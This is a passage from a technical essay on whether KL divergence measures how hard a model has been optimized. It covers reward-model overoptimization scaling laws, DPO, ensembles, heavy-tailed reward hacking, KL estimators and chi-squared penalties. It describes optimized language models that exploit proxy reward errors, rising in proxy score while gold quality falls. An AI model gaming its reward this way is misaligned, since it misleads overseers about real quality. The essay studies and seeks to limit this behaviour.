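For a stochastic sampler, step 3 requires no assumptions about the network. Each sampling step is a draw from a normal distribution with known mean and variance, so the sum gives the path KL of the sampler as it runs, with its learned scores and finite steps. The deterministic estimate is less robust because it assumes that the network's unconditional score is the true score of the base distribution.

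The two Gaussian prompts illustrate what the procedure would report. A path KL of 0.20 nats from the conditional model corresponds to γ = 3 for the prompt that narrows the variance to 1, and to about 2.1 for the prompt that narrows it to 0.5. With 100 independent copies of the first prompt, the path KL reaches 0.20 nats at a weight of only about 1.15, which barely changes each number in the image.

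## What do the scaling laws for reward-model overoptimization show about KL as a unit?

KL measures how far a guided model has moved, but whether it has moved too far depends on how the gold score changes as the KL grows. Researchers have mostly studied this relationship with language models and reward models. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, KL predicted the gold score well within one optimization method but poorly across methods. The KL at which the gold score peaked also depended on the quality of the proxy.

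### The experiment

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 language models on human demonstrations of instruction following to get the base distribution. They used the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

In the main runs, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes many small updates to the model's weights. To make the results comparable, they set the base model's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

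### Two laws

With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d·( α_bon − β_bon·d )

reinforcement learning: R = d·( α_RL − β_RL·log d )

The α coefficients describe the early rise in the gold score, and the β coefficients describe the loss that eventually outweighs it. β without a subscript is the coefficient of a KL penalty and appears in neither formula. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several shapes and keeping those that fitted the data and extrapolated best. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

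Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n the derivative is α_bon − 2β_bon·d, so the gold score is highest at

d = α_bon / (2β_bon), where R = α_bon² / (4β_bon)

For reinforcement learning the derivative is α_RL − β_RL·log d − β_RL, so the peak is at

d = exp( α_RL/β_RL − 1 ), where R = β_RL·d

(One caption in the paper gives α_bon/(2β_bon) as the maximum gold score, but by the formula it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

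The coefficients in the next table are invented for illustration. For each method, the second row lowers the β coefficient by a tenth, as a slightly better proxy might.

| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.108 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.10 | 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 |
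| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.09 | 10.3 | 106 | 0.93 |

With the original coefficients, both methods reach almost the same gold score, but reinforcement learning uses nearly nine times as much KL. Lowering β_bon by a tenth moves the best-of-n peak by about 1.5 nats, while the same change in β_RL nearly doubles the KL at the reinforcement learning peak, because that KL depends exponentially on α_RL/β_RL. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore cause a large error in the predicted reinforcement learning peak.

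Missing the peak by a moderate amount loses little of the gain, since both curves are flat near the top. Under the formulas, stopping at half the peak's KL gives 91% of the maximum gain for best-of-n and 95% for reinforcement learning, while continuing to twice the peak's KL gives 83% and 92%. The gain falls to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

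### Where the square root comes from

The laws use √KL partly because an ideal optimizer with a normally distributed reward would produce a straight line in it. For a tilt, combining the gain of λσ² with the KL of λ²σ²/2 gives

gain = σ·√(2·KL)

If the proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a proxy gain of √(2·KL) standard deviations raises the gold score by ρ·√(2·KL) of its own standard deviations. This matches the best-of-n law with α_bon = ρ√2 and β_bon = 0, so joint normality explains the rise in the gold score but not its later fall.

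Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy also selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attribute the observed fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

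No method can do better than the straight line when gold rewards are normally distributed under the base. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove this in a simplified model of preference learning. For any policy with a KL of K and any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A KL budget therefore limits how much a policy can gain.

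The limit depends on the reward having thin tails (extreme values are very rare). *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy's error has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any more useful than the base model. For example, suppose the proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, and that very high scores are errors. If a policy replaces one output in a thousand with outputs that score above a million, the average proxy score rises by about 2,000, but the KL is only about 0.02 nats. With a normally distributed reward, 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

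### What KL predicted correctly

The best evidence for KL as a unit is a prediction by Gao and colleagues. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it extrapolated well when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from low to high KL, but they chose that formula after seeing the high-KL data.

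The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α_RL worked for all proxy sizes, so only β_RL had to vary. A developer using the same set-up could therefore estimate the peak for a proxy of a new size before optimizing against it.

KL also gave consistent results across two sizes of language model. Gao and colleagues optimized models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. This is what we should see if KL is comparable across models, although two sizes from one model family are limited evidence.

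These curves average over many prompts, and individual prompts can look quite different. Gao and colleagues give the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a tornado, at −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was a pothole, at 0.55. The gold reward model rated the pothole above the sponge, although most people would probably prefer the sponge. The experiments measure only the gap between two reward models, so they leave out any gap between the gold model and human judgement.

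### PPO against best-of-n

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and far more before the score began to fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". KL fails as a common unit for the two methods because 10 nats is a large amount of optimization under best-of-n and a much smaller amount under PPO.

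In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the curves for PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. However, PPO initially needs a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, and its gold score later peaks higher.

The experiments with a KL penalty suggest that the proxy score should not replace KL. At any given KL, models trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than those trained without one, but no measurably higher gold score. KL was therefore the better predictor of the gold score within PPO, although the proxy score was better for comparing PPO with best-of-n. The proxy score also has no natural scale, and Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies before comparing them.

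The KL penalty acted like early stopping, making the KL level off sooner. PPO itself also limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version, which slows the growth of the total KL. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a figure of about 10 nats of KL before the gold score declines. That figure is specific to reinforcement learning and to the reward models OpenAI had in 2022. Hilton and Gao hoped that better reward models and better reinforcement learning would allow much larger KLs.

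### The peak moves with the proxy

A better proxy allows more optimization before the gold score falls, so no single KL value is safe for every proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't.

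Retraining the proxy during optimization should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues consider a process with k rounds, each starting with a new proxy trained on fresh labels. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the law becomes

R = d·( α_RL − β_RL·log d + β_RL·log k )

The d at the peak is then k times larger, and the KL is k² times larger. With α_RL = 0.3 and β_RL = 0.1, a second round would move the peak from 55 to 218 nats and double its gold score. The two assumptions are strong, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for large k. Even so, the KL from the original base doesn't indicate how much of the movement occurred under an outdated proxy.

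Aouad and colleagues looked for a more exact relation between the KL budget and the amount of training data. In their model, the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The proxy learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain is then at most

σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit has a second term because comparisons give no information about answers that don't appear in them. At most 2M answers appear in M comparisons, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The best a policy can do is pick the highest-rated of these relevant answers, and the maximum of N normal draws grows like √(2·log N), where N is about 2pM here. Once K exceeds log N, more KL can't raise the limit.

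They recommend letting the KL budget grow with log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons then adds about 0.7 nats, and going from 600 to 300,000 adds 6.2. Since p is a simplification that nobody can readily measure, the rule determines how fast the budget should grow but not how large it should be. The bound also doesn't explain why the gold score falls. With an ideal proxy for the available data, the average gold gain in their model equals the gain the proxy predicts, so extra KL would at worst be useless.

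The experiment used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, applied best-of-n, and recorded the highest average gold score. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak was close to linear in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one in log M explained 99.0%, which is little reason to prefer the square root. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. Replacing best-of-n with an approximate tilt gave much the same results. These tests concern the height of the peak, which is not enough to confirm the recommended KL budget.

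If the proxy is poor enough, the decline can begin almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007. An estimate from 84 questions is noisy, but accuracy also fell in a larger comparison of 320 questions before and after training, where 141 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

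A KL of 0.007 nats would be very small for a complete answer. But if the log recorded the average per token, a 300-token answer would have a KL of about 2 nats.

### Training directly on preferences

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the laws hold without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, of which DPO (direct preference optimization) is the best known, train the language model on pairs of answers. They make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, measuring both probabilities against the base model. The trained model contains an implicit reward, β·log(q/p), for the same reason that the reward in the tilted formula can be recovered from a fine-tuned model's probabilities.

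"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tested models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC. Each algorithm ran with seven values of the KL coefficient β. The paper measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold score. This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With the loosest KL constraints, the models often performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse.

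The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump in win rate against √KL but don't show which formula describes it. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the win rates against the square root of an approximate KL in the opposite direction, averaged under the base distribution. They found much the same hump, so the usual direction of KL had no special predictive power here.

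Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. At the same coefficients, the smallest model reached much higher KLs than the others and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues varied the size of the language model but kept the proxy fixed. In direct alignment, one network is both the language model and the proxy, so a smaller language model also means a weaker proxy. Consistent with this, the smaller models' implicit rewards depended more on answer length.

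*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) is harder to reconcile with a common KL threshold. It reports reinforcement learning runs with models of the same three sizes. The KL grew steadily in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion model severely overoptimized at similar KLs. Model size alone can't explain this, because the 2.8-billion model is the middle one. Its training was also unusually sensitive to the learning rate, and the KL from the base does not measure that sensitivity.

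### Ensembles of reward models

If the fall comes from one proxy's mistakes, combining several proxies should delay it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They optimized the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. In half of the experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, which is roughly how often human raters disagree.

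The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, the gold score did not decline over this range, whether or not the data was mislabelled. With the plain average, it did decline when the labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken proxy can still pull the average up. At the same n, and therefore the same KL, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Changing only the proxy was enough to make 8.4 nats an acceptable amount of optimization instead of too much.

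With PPO, the ensembles alone reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid the decline and scored considerably lower as a result.

The KL values in their PPO plots are not comparable with those for best-of-n, as Coste and colleagues point out. Besides the difference between the algorithms, they estimated the KL for PPO as the average of ½·(log(q/p))², because the simple average of log(q/p) is noisy and can come out negative. The squared version is accurate only when q and p are close. For a tilt of a normally distributed reward with a true KL of K, log(q/p) has mean K and variance 2K under q, so the estimate averages

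K + K²/2

The estimator gives 0.105 for a true KL of 0.1 nats but 60 for a true KL of 10. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cuts off its plots at an estimate of 150, which would correspond to a true KL of only about 16 nats. The distortion would be much smaller if the paper applied the formula to each token and summed the results. The choice of estimator alone can therefore make published KLs for PPO differ severalfold.

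### Finding the peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied methods that choose among a model's samples without changing its weights. For methods such as best-of-n, in which a higher setting always shifts probability toward outputs with higher proxy scores, they proved that the average gold score changes direction at most once as the setting rises. A single turning point would justify laws with one peak and make that peak easy to search for.

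The theorem allows any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for outputs whose proxy rank lies between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n its average is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This equals 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.30 at n = 20 and 0.99 at n = 500, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the gold reward rises and then falls as proxy rank increases. That may be common in practice, but a developer who sees the gold score start to fall can't be certain it won't recover.

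Khalaf and colleagues also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, generates that many outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the reward is the output's proxy rank, the method's KL exceeds that of the ideal tilt with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-n is also close to the tilt. Best-of-4 reaches an average rank of 0.8 with 0.64 nats, and the tilt needs 0.62. For methods this close to the tilt, equal KL means a nearly equal increase in average proxy rank. The large discrepancy that Gao and colleagues found was between best-of-n and PPO.

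Optimizing different proxies to similar KLs doesn't give similar gold scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues built proxies that agreed with the gold score except among the highest-scoring outputs, where they reversed the order. Best-of-n mostly selects from about the top 1/n of outputs, so reversing the order of the top 5% starts to affect selection at around n = 20, or a KL of about 2 nats, while reversing only the top 0.1% would do so at around n = 1,000, or about 6 nats.

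For a tilt, the average gold score changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between the gold and proxy scores among the tilted model's outputs. The gold score peaks where this covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues use a condition of this kind in HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting using outputs with both proxy and gold scores. They tested it with proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold score rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. Where optimizing the proxy lowered the gold score from the start, the best choice was the base model, at a KL of zero. HedgeTune needs gold scores for calibration, and a universal KL limit was attractive mainly because it would remove that need.

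## Why can the same KL mean different amounts of optimization?

Two models can have the same KL divergence from their base model and still differ greatly in how hard the optimizer has pushed them toward the objective. Some of the KL may come from changes that the objective doesn't reward. The reported KL may also be wrong, since researchers usually calculate it from a formula or estimate it from samples. An optimizer can also raise the average score greatly by making a very rare output with an extremely high score somewhat less rare, which adds little KL.

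### Change that earns no reward

The ideal tilt gives a benchmark for waste because no other distribution reaches the same average reward with less KL. Let q be any optimized model, and let t be the tilted distribution with the same average reward. For every output, log(t/p) equals λ·r − log Z, so its average depends only on the average reward and is the same under q as under t. Splitting log(q/p) into log(q/t) plus log(t/p) and averaging over q gives

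KL(q‖p) = KL(t‖p) + KL(q‖t)

Here KL(t‖p) is the least KL that could have earned the reward, and KL(q‖t) is the waste.

Suppose rewards under the base model are normally distributed, and training raises the average by 2 standard deviations. The minimum KL needed for this is 2 nats. Suppose training also makes the model write every answer as a bulleted list, which it previously did 5% of the time, and that this format is independent of the reward. That adds −log 0.05, or about 3 nats, for a total of 5. If all 5 nats had gone toward raising the reward, the average would have risen by 3.2 standard deviations instead of 2.

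How much KL do real methods waste? Best-of-n wastes very little, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the optimized model's output scores at least as high as a base output for the same prompt. This is simply the average rank among base outputs, so the highest win rate at a given KL comes from tilting the base by rank. The optimal policy has

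win rate = ( (c − 1)·eᶜ + 1 ) / ( c·(eᶜ − 1) )

KL = c × win rate − log( (eᶜ − 1)/c )

where c is the strength of the tilt. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). At n = 2 it wins 66.7% of the time, and the optimal policy with the same KL of 0.19 nats wins 67.6%. The gap is largest at n = 2 and never reaches one percentage point.

Best-of-n wastes more KL when the aim is a high score instead of a high rank. With normally distributed scores, best-of-19 uses 2.0 nats, but the ideal tilt achieves the same gain with only 1.69. About 15% of best-of-19's KL is therefore wasted, compared with almost none when the aim is a high rank.

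Waste is a natural explanation for PPO's much larger KL at the same gold score, but it can't be the only one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty reduced PPO's waste, which raised the proxy score at a given KL but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

Keeping KL low and reducing computation are also different aims. One can sample from the exact tilt by proposing candidates and rejecting most of them, but the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the range of the reward. Madhow and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by learning how much reward to expect from each partial output and adjusting the rejection rule accordingly. In a two-dimensional test, they matched the alignment strength of best-of-n with a seventh of the calls to the base model. With a diffusion model for text, the saving was 20% to 40%.

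### The exact KL of best-of-n

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n assumes that every sample has its own rank, so it overstates the KL when two samples can be the same answer. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the exact KL rises toward log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

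| n | Formula (nats) | Exact KL (nats) | Beirami and colleagues' estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The formula is an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n. Suppose we divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, ordered by score, with each segment as long as its answer's probability. Sampling then amounts to picking a random point on the line and returning the answer whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the highest. The formula gives the exact KL for the position of that point. The KL for the answer alone can be lower but not higher, because returning only the answer discards the point's position within the segment, and discarding information cannot increase a KL.

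The estimate in the last column uses ε, the base probability of the answer that best-of-n selected:

estimate = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + ( 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ) · log( (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε )

The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is the probability that none of n new samples would be the selected answer. If the answer is very rare, this factor is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the usual formula. If the answer is common, the factor is close to 0 and the estimate approaches −log ε, the KL of always giving that answer. In practice, one averages the estimate over many runs. The estimate never exceeds the value from the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true KL. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated tests, but they have not proved it.

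For long answers, the correction hardly matters. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer, so at n = 64 it is below 0.01 nats if no answer is more likely than about one in a million. Few paragraphs of text are more likely than that. Gui and colleagues defend the formula on these grounds.

Even when every answer is rare, the best-of-n formula can overstate the KL if the reward gives many answers the same score. Suppose a maths problem has many possible solutions, each very rare, but the grader marks them only right or wrong. If the base model succeeds one time in a hundred, the KL cannot exceed 4.6 nats, yet the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Published KLs for best-of-n can therefore be too high on multiple-choice questions and on any task with a pass/fail grader.

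### Sampling error

Other methods have no such formula, so researchers average log(q/p) over samples from q. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) studies how noisy this average is. If the reward is normally distributed and the tilt has a true KL of K nats, each log ratio has variance 2K. With 64 samples, the average would be negative more than a quarter of the time when the true KL is 0.01, and would typically be off by about 0.6 nats when the true KL is 10.

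A common remedy adds p/q − 1 to each log ratio. The extra term averages zero under q, provided q can still produce everything that p can, and the sum is never negative. But the extra term is enormous for any output that q has almost stopped producing and p still favours. In the same normal example, the variance of one sample changes from 2K to

e^(2K) − 1 − 2K

At K = 0.1 nats, the remedy lowers the variance from 0.2 to 0.02. Above about 0.63 nats it makes the estimate worse, and at 10 nats it raises the variance from 20 to almost 500 million. Amini and colleagues also found that the remedy can have unbounded variance.

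Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for every possible next token, not only the one it picks. At each position in a sampled answer, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds these up. Chance therefore affects the estimate only through which answers are sampled. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. When Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, this estimator was the most stable of those they tried.

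Measuring the path KL of a guided diffusion sampler requires sampling only to estimate the average over paths. In this respect, the KL of a stochastic image generator is easier to measure than that of a chatbot.

Sampling error shrinks as the number of samples grows, so it can't explain a large and repeatable difference such as the one between PPO and best-of-n. Sampling error does more harm when training penalizes an estimated KL, because optimization can exploit the errors in the estimate, as Gui and colleagues warn. In their comparison of trained chatbots, answer length varied widely without a matching difference in estimated KL.

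### Rare outputs with very high scores

Suppose one output has a base probability of one in a billion, and optimization raises it to 1% while scaling all others down in proportion. Then

KL = 0.01 × log(10⁷) + 0.99 × log(0.99) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.15 nats

Raising the probability of one output from one in a billion to 1% takes a KL of about 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. In a system that produces a million outputs a day, that output goes from appearing about once every three years to appearing 10,000 times a day. If its proxy score is 10,000 and the other outputs average zero, the average proxy score rises by 100. If the other scores have a standard deviation of 1, tilting the distribution over only those outputs, with the same KL, would raise the average by about 0.55.

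Best-of-n can't do this with a small KL, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. Raising the rare output's probability to 1% would take an n of about 10 million, which gives a KL of 15 nats. An exact tilt does it at λ = 0.0016, which barely changes the probabilities of ordinary outputs.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* extends this example to a theorem about heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Take a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t, where c is the gain one wants. The average rises by roughly c or more, and the cost is about

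KL ≈ (c/t) × [ log(c/t) − log P(reward above t) ]

If the reward has a heavy tail, −log P, where P is the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold t, grows more slowly than t. The KL needed for a given gain in average reward then goes to zero as t rises, so any gain can be achieved with an arbitrarily small KL. If the reward is normally distributed, −log P grows roughly as t²/2, so higher thresholds require a larger KL. In general, when the tail is light, a small KL allows only a small gain.

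For language models, the theorem requires only that the base model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average, and that the reward depends on the finished text. If errors in the proxy cause the heavy tail and the gold objective has a light tail, the gold score may never rise above the base model's.

More optimistic results require more assumptions. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus an independent error, the gold score and the error both have light tails, and the gold score has no upper limit. Then weakening the KL penalty raises the average gold score without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that real errors are probably not independent of quality. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, its error depends on length, which also affects how useful an answer is.

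*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were close to a normal distribution. On strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also close to normal, but the results for the larger model were ambiguous.

Random samples provide little evidence about events as rare as one in a billion, so the same study also searched for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequence it found scored only about 2 points above an ordinary answer, and its probability under the chat model was e^(−1,340). Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the theorem, by contrast, a tiny KL divergence is enough for an enormous gain. But the search covered only a tiny part of the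 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

A low-KL policy is also less worrying if no training method reaches it, which may be the case. Reinforcement learning learns from the outputs it samples, and it is unlikely to sample a one-in-a-billion output even once. This is less reassuring for methods that follow the proxy's gradient, such as classifier guidance, because the gradient can lead toward an image that the base model would almost never generate.

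The rare output is also easy to miss when estimating the KL from samples afterwards. Even if its probability is 1%, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of not containing it, and the estimated KL would then be −0.01 nats.

### Chi-squared divergence

The main rival to KL averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(q‖p) = the average of q(x)/p(x), over samples x from q, minus 1

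KL averages the log of the factor by which each output's probability changes, while chi-squared averages the factor itself and subtracts 1, with both averages weighted by the new probabilities. An output that becomes 10 million times more likely therefore enters the KL average as log(10⁷), about 16, but enters the chi-squared average as 10 million. If that output's probability rises from one in a billion to 0.01, chi-squared is about 0.01 × 10⁷, or 100,000.

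The table compares KL with chi-squared, proxy win rate and proxy score for the case where ordinary outputs have normally distributed proxy scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Change to the model | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Proxy win rate | Rise in average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 66.7% | 0.56 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 31 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| Always using a format that was 5% of outputs and doesn't affect the score | 3.00 | 19 | 50% | 0 |
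| Raising one output from one in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 50.5% | 100 |

By KL, the last change is the smallest. By chi-squared, it is comparable to best-of-200,000.

Chi-squared is useful because it limits how much the proxy's errors can matter. If the proxy's mean squared error on base samples is ε², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under q ≤ ε × √(1 + χ²)

In the rare-output case, suppose the whole score of 10,000 is an error. The mean squared error on base samples is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁸ = 0.1, which looks harmless. The limit is √(0.1 × 100,000) = 100, which is exactly how much the proxy overstates the average. No similar limit can hold in terms of KL and the mean squared error, because errors of this kind can have an arbitrarily large effect at a KL close to zero.

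Huang, Zhan and colleagues conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. They change one line of DPO so that it penalizes a mixture of chi-squared and KL. Their guarantee depends on how well the training data covers the one good policy that the model is compared with, while guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on how well the data covers every policy that training might have chosen.

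Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same idea to sampling. They define coverage, C, as 1 + χ² for the good policy that a method is trying to match. Even with unlimited computation, they prove, no method can avoid falling short of that policy by about ε·√C in the worst case. For best-of-n, the limit on the shortfall is roughly

C/n + ε·√n

apart from constants, logarithms and the range of the reward. The C/n term falls as more samples make a good answer more likely to appear, while ε·√n grows as the search reaches outputs that the proxy overrates. The best n is proportional to ε^(−2/3). A proxy with a tenth of the error therefore allows 4.6 times as many samples, which adds about 1.5 nats. This is a calculation from a worst-case bound, but it agrees with the experiments in which better proxies moved the peak to a higher KL.

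Their alternative to best-of-n draws from the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. That policy multiplies each base probability by a weight that grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. With the rare output scoring 10,000 and β = 1, a KL penalty would give that output almost all the probability. The chi-squared penalty raises its probability only to about one in 100,000, which adds 0.1 to the average score. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the chi-squared method was essentially monotone. Performance that starts above the method's guaranteed level can still decline toward it. The method also requires choosing β, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

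Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a limit that uses the correlation ρ between proxy and gold scores under the base. Measuring both gains in standard deviations,

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²)·χ² ) ]

For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy scores and ρ = 0.9, this guarantees a gold gain of 0.59 at n = 4 and 0.66 at n = 16. At n = 64 the guaranteed value is −0.10, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss. But if the proxy and gold scores are jointly normal, the actual gold gain at n = 64 is 0.9 × 2.34 = 2.1 and still rising with n. Chi-squared measures how much damage the proxy's errors could do, which may be far more than the damage they cause in practice.

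Switching from a KL penalty to a chi-squared penalty made little difference in the chatbot experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median gold score over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The KL runs varied by about 0.27, so the difference could be chance, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

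As a measure of optimization, chi-squared still counts changes that don't increase reward, as the format example in the table shows. It is also harder to estimate than KL, because a few rare outputs can account for almost all of its value, and it can become extremely large in high dimensions. In the Gaussian guidance example at γ = 3, the stochastic sampler's chi-squared from the unconditional model is 0.69. For 100 independent copies, 1 + χ² is raised to the 100th power, giving about 6 × 10²², while KL rises only from 0.42 to 42 nats. Using log(1 + χ²) fixes the scale, because it adds across independent parts, but it remains hard to estimate.

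### Soft best-of-n

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a method with two settings. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 it reproduces the base model, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If scores lie between 0 and R, its KL is at most

log( n / ( 1 + (n − 1)·exp(−λR) ) )

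With R = 1, this limit is 1.9 nats both for n = 64 with λ = 2 and for n = 8 with λ = 3.6. Their limit on regret, the shortfall from the best possible average gold score, treats those two settings differently. It has three parts:

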